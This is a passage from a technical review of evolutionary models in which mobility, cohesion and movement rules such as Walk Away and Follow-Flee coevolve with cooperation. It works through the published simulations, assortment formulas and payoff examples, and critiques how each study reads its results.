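Some of the disagreement arises because some results compare populations and others compare individuals within one population. The positive correlation of Le Galliard and colleagues is across populations that each evolve towards one combination of traits, whereas Koella's altruists and egoists live in the same population. Suppose that crowded populations evolve both more helping and more movement than sparse ones, and that the more selfish individuals in each population travel further. Helpers would then appear to move more if we compared population averages, but less if we compared neighbours.

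It is harder to explain why the population of Le Galliard and colleagues never split. Van Baalen and Rand had suggested in 1998 that selfish, mobile types might coexist with altruists who stay put, and the 2005 simulations allowed many types to exist at once. One likely reason is that individuals could move only to adjacent sites. Each step reduces a mobile egoist's births, yet it travels slowly and may spend much of its time among the egoists it has just produced. In models with separate patches, an egoist can leave all its relatives behind in a single move. Koella's egoists can send their offspring further away and also receive help from a distance.

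The type of network may also matter. Koella's altruists and egoists could form stripes, but a network with random links has no continuous regions where stripes could form. Giving individuals in Le Galliard and colleagues' model a heritable step length, on both a lattice and a random network, would show which of these differences prevents the split.

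## Why do cooperation and movement rise and fall in cycles?

Many models with heritable movement reach a steady state. Koella's altruists and egoists coexisted, and most populations in the model of Le Galliard and colleagues evolved towards one level of helping and one rate of movement. In other models, the share of cooperators keeps rising and falling for as long as the simulation runs. Suzuki and Kimura found such an oscillation in *Oscillatory dynamics in the coevolution of cooperation and mobility* (2011), where cooperativeness and mobility evolved together, as long as the benefit of cooperating was large relative to its cost. The individuals in their model could not recognise one another or remember past behaviour.

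The rule rb > c suggests why a fixed mix of cooperators and defectors is hard to reach. Leaving aside competition among relatives, the share of cooperators stays constant only if assortment r stays at c/b, but heritable movement keeps changing r. When a way of moving brings cooperators together, r rises and the cooperators who move that way spread. Defectors who move the same way end up among those cooperators and do even better, so they spread too and r falls again. Because these defectors become common only after the cooperators do, r can overshoot c/b in both directions.

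### Groups that travel together

Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki extended Suzuki and Kimura's model to find out what drives the oscillation. Individuals live on a 30 by 30 lattice, and each site can hold any number of them. Each individual inherits a strategy, a probability of moving in each generation, and four weights that set the odds of moving up, down, left or right. Individuals move without regard to their neighbours or their payoffs.

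Each generation begins with a game among the individuals on each site. A cooperator pays c to produce a benefit b, which the others on its site share equally. If k of the n − 1 others cooperate, a defector earns kb/(n − 1) and a cooperator earns c less than that. An individual alone on its site earns nothing. Each individual then has one offspring with probability

(payoff + c) / (b + c).

After these births, each individual dies with probability 0.4, and the survivors move or stay according to their inherited traits. Strategies mutate with probability 0.001, turning a cooperator into a defector or the reverse. Movement traits also mutate, usually by small amounts.

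In the standard runs, the benefit was 3.5 times the cost. At that ratio, a member of an all-cooperator group reproduces with probability 0.78, and a member of an all-defector group with 0.22. If newborns face the same risk of death as everyone else, a group of cooperators grows by about 7% per generation and a group of defectors shrinks by 27%. A mixed group grows only while more than 80% of its members cooperate, so any group that defectors take over shrinks.

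In one run that Ichinose and colleagues describe, a group of cooperators formed in generation 931 and spread downwards as it grew. By generation 976 defectors had appeared in the middle of it, and by generation 997 they had exploited almost all of its cooperators. By then a second group was growing at the top of the lattice. It also moved downwards, and defectors had overrun it by generation 1062. A third group then repeated the sequence. In another run the groups travelled to the right, so no direction is better in itself.

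Cooperators gain from sharing a direction because they can help only those on their own site. Two cooperators who leave a site at the same time land together a quarter of the time if they choose directions at random. If both move down with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.05, they land together 73% of the time. They could also stay together by not moving, but defectors exploited groups that stayed put.

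Ichinose and colleagues call the pattern chasing, although the defectors cannot sense or follow anyone. A mutant defector is born inside a group of cooperators and travels with it because it inherits its cooperating parent's movement with at most a small change. A group can move away from defectors elsewhere on the lattice, but not from those its own members produce.

### Does selection favour a direction?

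To measure how directed the movement became, Ichinose and colleagues calculated the entropy of the four weights d₁ to d₄:

H = −(d₁ log₂ d₁ + d₂ log₂ d₂ + d₃ log₂ d₃ + d₄ log₂ d₄).

H is 0 for an individual that always moves in one direction and 2 for one that chooses all four directions equally often. The researchers averaged H over generations 1000 to 2000 in 1,000 runs, excluding runs that ended in extinction. The average was between 0 and 2 at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tried, and they concluded that selection favours directional movement.

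This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any set of weights gives an entropy between the extremes. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85, and mutation could produce such a set without selection. A fairer comparison would be a population whose weights mutate but don't affect movement. Entropy also describes one individual at a time, so it would be just as low if individuals favoured different directions. The pictures of whole groups crossing the lattice together are stronger evidence.

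Ichinose and colleagues also compared extinction rates over 1,000 runs when direction evolved with those under two preset rules. When everyone moved in random directions, cooperators and defectors still oscillated, but the population died out more often than when direction evolved. When everyone moved upwards, the population died out quickly. The three cases ranked the same when they changed the ratio of benefit to cost, the initial density or the mutation rate. They explain that random movers can't keep a group together, while individuals who all move upwards can't get away from defectors.

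The upward rule could also have caused the rapid extinction by dividing the lattice into 30 separate rings of 30 sites. An individual that only moves up never leaves its column, and neither do its descendants, so nobody can recolonise a ring once it is empty. The comparison with random movement is more informative because random movers can reach the whole lattice. Even so, a lower extinction rate doesn't explain why directed movement evolved, because selection within a run acts on differences between individuals, not between whole populations.

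### New defectors and new cooperators

The cycles disappeared when Ichinose and colleagues switched off strategy mutation. In 89 of 100 runs the population passed 100,000, which they counted as growth without limit, and in the other 11 it died out. Crowding does not reduce births or raise deaths in this model, so nothing limits the cooperators' growth once the defectors are gone. At 7% growth per generation, 1,000 cooperators become 100,000 in about 70 generations.

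Another test without mutation started with the whole population on one site, all cooperators except for one defector. Either the cooperators again grew without limit, or the defector's descendants took over the group from the inside and no new groups of cooperators followed.

In the 89 runs that grew without limit, cooperators were plentiful, and the cycle stopped because no new defectors appeared among them. This suggests that mutation matters mainly because it supplies defectors, and not, as Ichinose and colleagues conclude, the cooperators who found new groups. Allowing mutation in only one direction would show whether the cycle also needs new cooperators.

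An earlier model suggests that cooperation may rise and fall in cycles even when the chance of moving is fixed. *On the Dynamic Persistence of Cooperation* (Sella and Lachmann, 2000) gives cooperators and defectors the same small chance of moving to an adjacent site. Each site can hold many individuals, and a population of cooperators can maintain itself while a population of defectors dies out. A single cooperator moves to an empty site and founds a population. Later a defector appears there by mutation or migration, its descendants take over, and the site becomes empty again. Before that happens, other cooperators have left for empty sites nearby. Cooperation persists if each population founds one other, on average, before it dies out.

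Local cycles of growth and ruin therefore do not require heritable movement. They can also end because cooperators do too well. In Sella and Lachmann's model the payoffs are growth factors, with T > R > 1 > P > S. If nothing limits the size of a population, the number of cooperators who leave it for every defector who leaves is about

[(1 − P) / (R − 1)] × [(R − S) / (T − P)].

With T = 1.2, P = 0.95 and S = 0.8, this ratio is 4.2 when R = 1.01 but only 0.87 when R = 1.06. In the simulations, cooperation persisted at R = 1.01 and died out at R = 1.06, with the threshold at about 1.0175. A population that grows faster is larger when the first defector arrives, so it supports more defectors, who then spread to neighbouring sites. This effect may not occur in populations with an upper limit on their size. For those populations, Sella and Lachmann showed that the ratio can be arbitrarily high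 if mutation and migration are rare enough.

### Staying close instead of moving in step

Cooperators can also stay together by being attracted to their neighbours. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017) simulated individuals that move through continuous space, either under their own power, like fish in a shoal, or carried by a turbulent fluid, like microbes in the sea. Each individual inherits a strategy and a level of cohesion, its tendency to stay close to others. Individuals within a certain distance of one another form a group. Cohesion reduces fitness, and stronger cohesion reduces it more, since animals must keep track of their neighbours and cells must make sticky material.

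Within a group, the payoffs are the same as in the model of Ichinose and colleagues, but a lone cooperator still loses c. Individuals reproduce according to their relative payoffs and then die, and the population size stays constant. Offspring start life at random places, so groupmates are no more closely related than strangers. This rules out the clustering of relatives that supports altruism in the models of Koella and of Le Galliard and colleagues. Individuals also can't tell who cooperates.

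Joshi and colleagues started every simulation with defectors that had no cohesion, but cooperation and cohesion still evolved together at speeds spanning several orders of magnitude. Both traits stayed low at very low and very high speeds because groups did not form. At intermediate speeds, groups kept merging and splitting, and neither trait settled at a constant level.

To find out whether the two traits depend on each other, the researchers ran simulations in which only one could evolve. In one baseline for cooperation, individuals had no cohesion and met only by chance. In the other, cohesion carried no penalty, so everyone became highly cohesive and joined a single large group. There were more cooperators when both traits evolved than in either baseline. Cohesion was also higher than in a population without cooperators, where it carries a penalty but brings no help from others.

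### Measuring assortment in groups

In a population of groups, r is the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's groupmates minus the same average for defectors. Let N be the size of the population and p the share of it that cooperates, and let group g have n members, k of whom cooperate. Each of its k cooperators has k − 1 cooperators among its n − 1 groupmates, while each of its n − k defectors has k. Summing over all groups and dividing by the total numbers of cooperators and defectors gives

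r = (1 / Np) Σ k(k − 1)/(n − 1) − (1 / N(1 − p)) Σ k(n − k)/(n − 1).

Lone individuals have no groupmates, so they add nothing to either sum. This is Joshi and colleagues' formula, rearranged.

Suppose there are two groups of four, one with three cooperators and the other with one. In the first group, two of each cooperator's three groupmates are cooperators. The lone cooperator in the second group has no cooperating groupmates, so the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's groupmates is 0.5. The average for defectors is also 0.5, because all of the first group's defector's groupmates cooperate, as does one in three groupmates of each defector in the second group. Since the two averages are equal, r is zero, as in a well-mixed population, even though the groups look sorted.

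With two groups of ten that contain eight cooperators and two cooperators, the result is different:

| | In the group with eight | In the group with two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators among a cooperator's groupmates | 7/9 | 1/9 | 0.64 |
| Share of cooperators among a defector's groupmates | 8/9 | 2/9 | 0.36 |

The averages are weighted by how many cooperators or defectors are in each group, since eight of the ten cooperators are in one group and eight of the ten defectors are in the other. Here r is 0.29, so cooperators increase if the benefit is more than about 3.5 times the cost.

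When all groups have the same size n, the formula reduces to

r = (nF − 1) / (n − 1),

where F is the variance in the share of cooperators between groups, divided by p(1 − p). If every group has the same share, F is zero and r is −1/(n − 1), which is negative because a cooperator can't be its own groupmate. Groups that form at random have an F of 1/n on average, and r is then zero. The three-and-one split of the groups of four has exactly this much variation, so it is no more sorted than chance would typically make it.

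Grouping helps cooperators only if they group differently from defectors. If everyone had the same intermediate level of cohesion, a baseline that Joshi and colleagues left out, the population would still form many groups. But cooperators and defectors would join them in the same way, so the formula suggests that r should be close to zero and cooperation should not spread.

### An arms race over cohesion

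In the simulations, r was positive when cooperators were more cohesive than defectors, and the share of cooperators then changed roughly in proportion to rb − c. The two types were equally cohesive on average over many generations, but they differed in any one generation. Defectors' cohesion changed about one generation after cooperators' did.

Joshi and colleagues interpret these cycles as an arms race. Cooperators do better if they are more cohesive than defectors, and defectors do better if they match the cooperators' cohesion and join their groups. Earlier models by Garcia, De Monte and colleagues had assumed that cooperators were more adhesive than defectors or had linked adhesion to strategy. In Joshi and colleagues' model, cooperators evolved to be more cohesive than defectors even though strategy and cohesion could evolve independently.

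Inheritance could explain some of the delay, even without selection for defectors to match cooperators' cohesion. If a cohesive cooperator's offspring mutates into a defector, it keeps its parent's cohesion, which raises the defectors' average cohesion a generation later. The travelling defectors described by Ichinose and colleagues acquire their direction in the same way.

To see why the race never ends, Joshi and colleagues analysed a simpler model in which individuals are either cohesive or solitary. Cooperators lose ground to defectors within both parts of the population. They can still increase overall if cohesive individuals include more cooperators than solitary ones do and are growing in number. When solitary cooperators are rare, cohesive individuals increase if the share of cooperators among them is above about

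cₛ / (bν − c),

where cₛ is the cost of being cohesive and ν is (n − 1)/n for groups of average size n. With b = 100, c = 0.1, cₛ = 2 and groups of ten, the threshold is only 2.2%.

The cycle starts when almost everyone is solitary. Cohesive individuals are so rare that a few mutants who are both cohesive and cooperative can raise the share of cooperators among them above the threshold where the help groups provide outweighs the disadvantages of cohesion. Cohesion then spreads quickly, and cooperation rises with it. Once almost everyone is cohesive, cooperators are no more likely than defectors to be grouped with other cooperators, so their share falls. When it drops below the threshold, the population becomes solitary again.

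This cycle restarts only by chance, through mutation and random group formation. Without the terms for these processes, the equations show cooperators declining steadily among both cohesive and solitary individuals. Cohesion then disappears too, leaving only solitary defectors. The equations have no stable mix of cooperators and defectors.

Chance has the most influence when cohesive individuals are rare. In a population of 500 with only five cohesive members, a single cooperator among the five is 20% of the cohesive group, far above the threshold. If all 500 are cohesive, 12 must be cooperators to pass the threshold. The cost of cohesion therefore helps cooperators return, because it makes cohesive individuals rare again after cooperation has collapsed. A higher cost of cohesion also led to more cooperators in the spatial simulations, though the effect was small for individuals that drifted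 with the fluid.

Joshi and colleagues compare cohesion to a greenbeard, biologists' term for a trait that brings cooperators together and is associated with cooperating. Defectors can evolve the same trait, and in some models cooperators then escape by evolving a new one, which defectors later copy. With cohesion, cooperators have no new signals to evolve and instead escape by losing cohesion when they are rare, which helps them only because cohesion reduces fitness.

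### What the cycles depend on

These models share a sequence in which cooperators gather, defectors join them and cooperation has to start again elsewhere or later:

| Model | What keeps cooperators together | How defectors reach them | Where cooperators start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella and Lachmann | Living on the same site | By mutation or migration | On empty sites nearby |
| Ichinose and colleagues | A shared direction | Mutants keep the group's direction | Elsewhere on the lattice |
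| Joshi and colleagues | Higher cohesion | Defectors become as cohesive | Among the few cohesive individuals in a mostly solitary population |

All three need, or at least allow, new mutants at some stage, but too many would be harmful. In a simplified version of Sella and Lachmann's model, migration must be more frequent than mutation, so that a population sends out at least one cooperator before it produces a defector. Their simulation in which cooperation persisted had three migrations for every mutation. On a lattice this margin has to be larger, because defectors also arrive from neighbouring sites.

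The size of the mutations may also matter. In these models, one mutation turns a full cooperator into a full defector, which can ruin a group that had no defectors. In the model of Le Galliard and colleagues, an offspring helps only slightly more or less than its parent, which may be one reason most of their populations settled instead of cycling. Giving individuals in the model of Ichinose and colleagues a graded level of cooperation would test this.

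A variable population size makes cycles easier to sustain, since defectors die when they have no cooperators left to exploit, leaving empty space. *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019) treats empty sites as a third strategy, which replaces defectors and is then replaced by cooperators. Empty sites thus have much the same role as abstainers in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma. But the model of Joshi and colleagues cycles even with a constant population size. Solitary living has the role of empty space in that model, because a defector with no groupmates has nobody to exploit.

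The benefit of cooperating also has to be large, but how large depends on what else reduces the players' success. With a death rate of 0.4, a group made up only of cooperators in the model of Ichinose and colleagues grows only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, again assuming that newborns face the same risk. In the simpler model of Joshi and colleagues, the benefit must also outweigh the cost of cohesion. With c = 0.1, cₛ = 2 and groups of ten, cohesive individuals cannot gain from cohesion unless b is at least 23 times c, even if they all cooperate.

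The main simulations of Joshi and colleagues used a benefit 1,000 times the cost. At that ratio, cooperators increase whenever r is above 0.001, which in groups of ten requires less than 1% more variation between groups than chance produces. The simulations therefore show that very slight sorting can sustain cooperation when the benefit is far larger than the cost, but they provide much less evidence about cooperation at a ratio such as 3.5, where r would have to reach 0.29.

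Local cycles at different stages can cancel out in the totals, as in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. Sella and Lachmann's lattice as a whole reached a steady state although every population on it eventually died. In *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, the oscillations shrank as the system grew, and the shares approached constant values in the limit of an infinite population. The lattice of Ichinose and colleagues has only 900 sites and room for a few travelling groups at a time, so the swings in their totals might also fade on a much larger lattice, although each group could still grow and collapse as before.

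Population-wide cycles can also occur without chance events to restart them. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, players inherit a strategy and a preference for one of two public resources, which is a simple form of choosing where to go. Under the model's equations, the shares of each type can either settle into a fixed mix or cycle regularly, depending on the parameters and the starting point.

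## Which rules for leaving and staying evolve when players can react to their neighbours?

In the models that cycle, individuals can't tell who cooperates, and they move the same way whoever is near them. If players can respond to their neighbours, selection can act on their rule for when to leave and when to stay. Such a rule lets cooperators get away from defectors, but defectors can use the same information to find cooperators to exploit, so it isn't obvious which type gains.

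Cooperators may have an advantage because a partnership lasts only as long as both partners stay. Two cooperators both do well by staying, but in any pair that includes a defector, at least one player would usually do better elsewhere.

### Walking away

The simplest rule of this kind is Walk Away, which Athena Aktipis introduced in 2004. A player stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. Players wander over a grid, form pairs when they meet, and need the energy they earn from the game to survive and reproduce. They don't remember former partners. Aktipis explains that defectors spend more time alone because pairs that include a defector break up, while cooperators stay together.

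Cooperators can earn more than defectors if they stay together long enough, even when most players looking for partners are defectors. Suppose the payoffs per round are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, players earn nothing during the four rounds it takes to find a partner, and one in ten of the players looking for partners is a cooperator. If a pair of cooperators lasts 50 rounds and every other pair breaks up after one, a cooperator averages about 1.5 points per round and a defector about 0.3. If pairs of cooperators lasted only five rounds, both types would average about 0.3.

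Mistakes shorten these partnerships. When each partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair of cooperators stays together for about 50 rounds, but at 10% it stays together for about five.

Walk Away competed with tit-for-tat and other strategies in the 2004 simulations. With the same payoffs, a tit-for-tat player paired with a constant defector soon defects too, and then earns 1 point per round for as long as the pair lasts. Leaving is better only if searching for a new partner earns more than 1 point per round on average, which here requires at least 5% of the available partners to be cooperators. Walk Away therefore does best when cooperators are reasonably common and quick to find.

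In later simulations, Walk Away cooperators did worse as mistakes became more common and as the population became sparser, because they then spent more time without a partner after each departure. When they competed only against cooperators who never left, the cooperators who stayed regularly won, because there were no defectors to escape and leaving only broke up good partnerships over mistakes.

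The rule also works in groups. In *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (Aktipis, 2011), individuals play a public goods game and leave groups whose returns fall below a threshold. Cooperators had a selective advantage when the threshold was high, which meant they tolerated few defectors. This agrees with Kroumi's finding that sensitive cooperators do better than tolerant ones.

A player needs to know only its own payoff to follow Walk Away. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes the rule as a social version of a foraging rule, under which an animal stays where conditions are good and otherwise leaves. An animal that already leaves exhausted feeding grounds could leave uncooperative neighbours in the same way. Defectors can follow the rule just as easily. A defector stays while it earns a high payoff among cooperators, then leaves once they have gone and its payoff falls.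 Its disadvantage is that it has to search again more often.

### Responding to good and bad experiences

Walk Away changes where a player goes but not how it plays. In a 2005 model by Ian Hamilton and Michael Taborsky, both responses can evolve. An individual's last experience can affect whether it leaves its group and, separately, whether it cooperates next time. A player can therefore leave after a bad experience and keep cooperating, or stay and stop cooperating.

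Generalised reciprocity means cooperating with anyone after receiving help from anyone. Individuals don't need to remember who did what, but this also means they can't single out a defector for punishment. An individual that meets a defector withholds help from its next partner, who may be a cooperator and will then withhold help in turn. Leaving partly makes up for this, because an individual can get away from a defector without knowing which groupmate defected. Hamilton and Taborsky found that generalised reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable when it evolves together with rules for leaving.

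### Letting selection choose the responses

Aktipis wrote the Walk Away rule in advance and tested how well it did. Maud Gibbons, Colm O'Riordan and Josephine Griffith instead gave players random combinations of simple responses and let selection choose among them. In Gibbons, Griffith and O'Riordan (2019), in *The Impact of Environmental and Evolutionary Factors on the Emergence of Cooperation*, 100 players live on a square grid with eight neighbouring sites each. Half are cooperators and half defectors. Each player also inherits eight binary digits, two for each of four situations:

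- it has only cooperators as neighbours
- it has only defectors as neighbours
- it has both, and is responding to the cooperators
- it has both, and is responding to the defectors

The two digits select one of four responses: stay, follow, flee or move at random. This makes 256 possible movement rules. A player without neighbours always takes a random step.

A player follows a neighbour by giving one point to each site next to that neighbour, including the player's own site. It flees a neighbour by giving one point to each site that isn't next to that neighbour. It adds up the points for all its neighbours and moves to the free site with the highest total. For example, suppose a player follows cooperators and flees defectors, and has a cooperator diagonally above and to the left and a defector directly below. The site directly above the player scores two, because it is next to the cooperator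 but not the defector.

Players accumulate payoffs over a generation of s steps. Then the r lowest scorers die and the r highest scorers each leave one copy, which inherits both the game strategy and the movement rule. There is no mutation, so only rules carried by the first 100 players can spread.

In runs that cooperators won, the most common rule was to follow cooperators and flee defectors, which Gibbons and colleagues call Follow-Flee. The part of this rule that applies when both types are present appeared in 35% of the evolved rules, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The next most common combination was to move at random in response to cooperators and flee defectors, which often leads to the same site as Follow-Flee.

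Responses to cooperators alone were under weaker selection, because staying and following both keep the players together. Follow-Flee improves on Walk Away in this respect, since Walk Away lets a player leave a defector but does nothing to keep it near cooperative neighbours. In *Promoting the Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemma Games* (2019), Gibbons also reports that Follow-Flee beat other movement strategies in direct tests across a wide range of settings.

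The payoffs in this model are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a cooperator earns nothing whether it is next to a defector or alone. But if it stays, the defector earns five points per step, and because players reproduce according to their rank, a rival's gain can push a cooperator down the ranking. Fleeing also gives the cooperator a chance to find another cooperator.

### Pairs, groups and the response to defectors

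*Evolution of Cooperation in N-player Social Dilemmas* (Gibbons, O'Riordan and Griffith, 2016) describes an earlier model that lets us compare playing a separate game with each neighbour to playing one game with all of them together. If i of the N players in a game cooperate, each player receives 5i/N and each cooperator loses 3. In a two-player game, each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5.

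The responses below come from 100 runs of each version that ended in cooperation:

| Neighbours | Response | Separate games | One group game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Stay | 85% | 73% |
| | Follow | 15% | 27% |
| Defector | Flee | 41% | 75% |
| | Move at random | 34% | 22% |
| | Follow | 16% | 2% |
| | Stay | 9% | 1% |
| Both | Follow the cooperator, flee the defector | 44% | 52% |
| | Flee both | 20% | 34% |
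| | Follow both | 27% | 3% |
| | Flee the cooperator, follow the defector | 9% | 11% |

Players avoid defectors much more strictly in the group game than when they play each neighbour separately. The payoffs may explain this, because in separate games a cooperating neighbour can be worth keeping even if a defector comes with it. A cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 1.5 from two separate games but only 0.33 from a game of three. With a second defecting neighbour, it still earns 1 from separate games, but it loses 0.5 in the group game and would do better alone.

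About a tenth of the rules make players flee cooperators and follow defectors, which looks like a mistake. Gibbons and colleagues point out that once the defectors have gone, there is no more selection against staying near them, so bad responses that survive until then can remain.

At a density of 11%, cooperators won 33% of runs with separate games and 26% with group games, which fits the usual finding that cooperation is harder in groups. On sparser grids, they won about 80% of runs with group games but slightly more than half with separate games. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that players meet defectors less often on sparse grids, and that several defectors in one group reduce each other's gains. The stricter avoidance that evolves in group games may also help, since it works best with plenty of room.

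### What defectors do with the same information

Defectors have the same kinds of response as cooperators and could evolve to pursue them. In the 2016 runs that defectors won, they evolved to follow cooperators, flee other defectors, and follow both when both were present. In the 2019 model, Follow-Flee was not among defectors' common rules, and Gibbons and colleagues conclude that defectors are under much less pressure to move well than cooperators are.

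The researchers recorded the rules at the end of each run, which weakens this evidence. By then the winning defectors had no cooperators left to follow, and perhaps had not had any for thousands of steps, so a rule that was excellent for catching cooperators could have become rare in the meantime. The payoffs also differ between the models. Two defectors earn nothing from each other in the 2016 model but 1 point each in the 2019 model, so a defector in the 2019 model gives up a small income when it flees another defector.

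Gibbons and colleagues ran a better test by starting new runs with the movement rules that had evolved most often, giving cooperators the cooperators' rules and defectors the defectors' rules. Both types could now move well from the first step, and cooperators gained more from this than defectors did. Cooperators did far better than when everyone started with random rules, and they won every group-game run at densities of about 10% or less. With separate games, they also won every run at some higher densities. However, the defectors' rules had evolved against less skilful cooperators, and might have been better if they had evolved against expert ones.

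### Density, lifespan and where offspring start

Follow-Flee can evolve only if cooperators survive long enough for selection to favour it. In the 2019 model, crowding made this difficult. When offspring started at random sites, cooperators rarely won on the smallest grids, but on the largest, where players filled 3% of the sites, they won almost every run over a wide range of settings. Gibbons and colleagues describe the crowded grids as close to fully connected. They must mean that players can reach one another quickly, because even on the smallest grid a randomly placed player has only about two neighbours.

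Cooperation was also most likely when generations were short and many players died in each. With 35 deaths every five steps, cooperators won 93% of runs at a density of 6%. With few deaths and long generations, they hardly ever won at any density. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of deaths, but the results are clear. Gibbons and colleagues explain that cooperators have to evolve good movement before defectors overrun them. Fast turnover also speeds up the spread of defectors, so this can't be the whole explanation. Short generations probably also give defectors born at random sites too little time to find a cluster of cooperators before the scores are counted.

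When offspring started next to their parents instead, cooperators won nearly every run in most settings, and density hardly mattered. Follow-Flee was less common among the winners. Clusters that had formed through movement now formed through births, so selection on movement was weaker.

Some of these effects are the opposite of what happens with Walk Away, whose cooperators do worse in sparse populations and can also do worse when offspring stay close. The difference may arise because every cooperating neighbour adds to a player's score in Gibbons and colleagues' model, so a cluster is worth building and staying in. Walk Away players interact in pairs and gain nothing from a third cooperator. For them, a sparse population mainly means a longer search, and births close to the parent can place a defector's offspring near the most vulnerable cooperators.

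### Inheriting a tendency to stay

Players can also share one response to their neighbours and inherit only how strongly they tend to stay. Igor Erovenko, Mark Broom and colleagues use this approach in a model of animals that leave home to look for food and return to breed. Erovenko and Broom (2024), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Mobile Population on Random Networks*, describe a network of places, each of which is home to one individual. Everyone starts at home, then stays or moves to a random adjacent place in each of ten steps, and plays a public goods game with whoever is there. An individual stays with probability

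h = α / [α + (1 − α)S^β].

Here α is an individual's inherited staying propensity, between 0 and 1, and β is the number of cooperators minus the number of defectors among its companions. S now sets how strongly individuals react to their companions and is no longer a payoff. Values of S near zero mean a strong reaction. An individual stays with probability α when alone. With S = 0.03, the value in the main simulations, an individual with α = 0.2 stays 20% of the time when alone, 89% of the time with one cooperator and less than 1% of the time with one defector.

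In the game, everyone receives 1 per step. A cooperator gives up 0.04, even when it is alone, and produces a benefit of 0.4, which its companions share. A player loses λ each time it moves.

Cooperators and defectors use the same formula, so any advantage comes from what happens when they meet. If a defector joins two cooperators with α = 0.2, each cooperator now has one cooperator and one defector as companions and leaves with probability 0.8. The defector has two cooperators as companions, so it almost certainly stays, but it will probably soon be alone. Cooperators in larger groups are much less likely to leave. In a group of five cooperators and one defector, each cooperator has four cooperators and one defector as companions, so it stays, even though the defector earns 1.40 per step and the cooperators earn 1.28.

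When a whole population cooperates, the best staying propensity depends on the cost of moving. It is between 0.01 and 0.2 when moving is free, because cooperators gain by finding each other quickly, and rises to 0.6 or 0.7 when a move costs 0.9. In a population of defectors, the best propensity is always 0.99, the highest value available, because there are no cooperators to find.

The researchers studied two situations. In one, mutations of strategy are rare, so the population has already evolved its best staying propensity when a single mutant with the other strategy appears. Selection favours a mutant if it takes over more often than the 1 in 50 expected by chance. In the other, strategy and staying propensity mutate equally often. The simulations then start with 25 individuals of each type, who have the staying propensities that are best against each other, and selection favours the type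 that takes over more than half the time. These are the results for 50 individuals on three simple networks:

| Network | Strategy mutations rare | Both traits mutate equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (all places connected) | Cooperators favoured up to λ = 0.2; above that, neither type can invade | Cooperators favoured up to 0.8, defectors at 0.9 |
| Circle | Cooperators favoured up to 0.3, defectors above | Neutral at 0, cooperators favoured from 0.1 to 0.4, defectors above |
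| Star (all places connected to one hub) | Each type can invade the other up to 0.3; defectors favoured above | Defectors favoured up to 0.3 and from 0.8; neutral between |

Rare mutations give cooperators a chance to spread when movement costs are low. Defectors that have evolved without cooperators hardly ever move, so when a cooperator's lineage grows to two or three, its members can search for one another and then stay together with little disturbance.

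When the types evolve side by side, some cost of moving helps cooperators. On the complete network, Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism, determine the evolution*, found that cooperators had close to even chances when moving was free, did best at intermediate costs and lost at the highest. They explain that defectors still find groups to exploit, but spend less time in them when moving is costly. A cooperator can stop searching when it finds another cooperator, while a defector has to move on whenever its victims leave. In the earlier example with Walk Away, a defector starts a new search every five rounds and a cooperator every ten, so a fixed cost per search takes twice as much from the defector. If the cost is too high, however, it also keeps cooperators from finding each other.

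In Bara and colleagues' pollution game, a low cost of moving hurt cooperation instead, because lone cooperators had no reason to move. In the model discussed here, a lone cooperator bears the cost of helping even though nobody benefits, and it has at least as much reason to move as a defector. Whether a cost of moving favours cooperators therefore depends on whether cooperators or defectors need to move more often.

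The shape of the network affects how easily cooperators can escape defectors. On a star, everyone who leaves an outer place arrives at the hub, where defectors find the cooperators gathered. On a circle, a fleeing individual can move only to one of the two neighbouring places. Erovenko and Broom also tested four kinds of random network. When strategy mutations were rare, most of these gave the same outcomes as the complete network once each place had between 6 and 12 connections on average, compared with 49 in the complete network.

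In models with immobile players, by contrast, cooperation can evolve only under some rules for births and deaths, and only if the ratio of benefit to cost is greater than the average number of neighbours. Mobile cooperators do best on a complete network of 50, where cooperation should fail by this condition because the ratio here is 10. Pires and colleagues tested six rules for births and deaths and found that the choice seldom changed the outcome, although defectors did somewhat better when low payoffs raised the risk of dying rather than reducing the chance of reproducing.

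In all these simulations, the reaction to company was strong, carried no penalty and was the same for everyone. Defectors would presumably also gain from reacting strongly, since this keeps them with cooperators, so a useful next step would be to let S evolve separately in each type.

### Paying for the ability to react

Watching neighbours takes time and effort, even for players who end up staying. *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2022) models this by deducting 0.08 from mobile players' payoffs whether they move or not. Four strategies compete on a square lattice: immobile cooperators, immobile defectors, mobile cooperators and mobile defectors. Mobile players leave when fewer than half of their neighbours cooperate or when they have no neighbours. They step to a random empty site next to their own and may then copy a neighbour there. All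 players play the public goods game and copy complete strategies, including the ability to move, by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

Mobile cooperators survived under a wide range of conditions, mostly at low and intermediate densities. Mobile defectors survived only where the lattice was crowded and the multiplication factor was moderate. There, they lived alongside immobile cooperators who provided enough income to cover the fee. Elsewhere, they tended to run into compact clusters of cooperators, who earned more and converted them. Immobile defectors lasted longer because some had no successful neighbours to copy.

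Lee and colleagues emphasise that the fee harms defectors more than cooperators. But their results suggest that something other than the fee eliminates mobile defectors, since the range in which they survived hardly depended on it, and they lost to immobile defectors even without it. An immobile defector surrounded by its own kind can only copy another immobile defector, so its turn changes nothing. A mobile defector moves before copying and often lands next to an immobile one. The two earn the same, so the mobile defector copies the immobile type half the time. This disadvantage depends on players copying straight after moving, and it might disappear if they first had time to profit from the new site.

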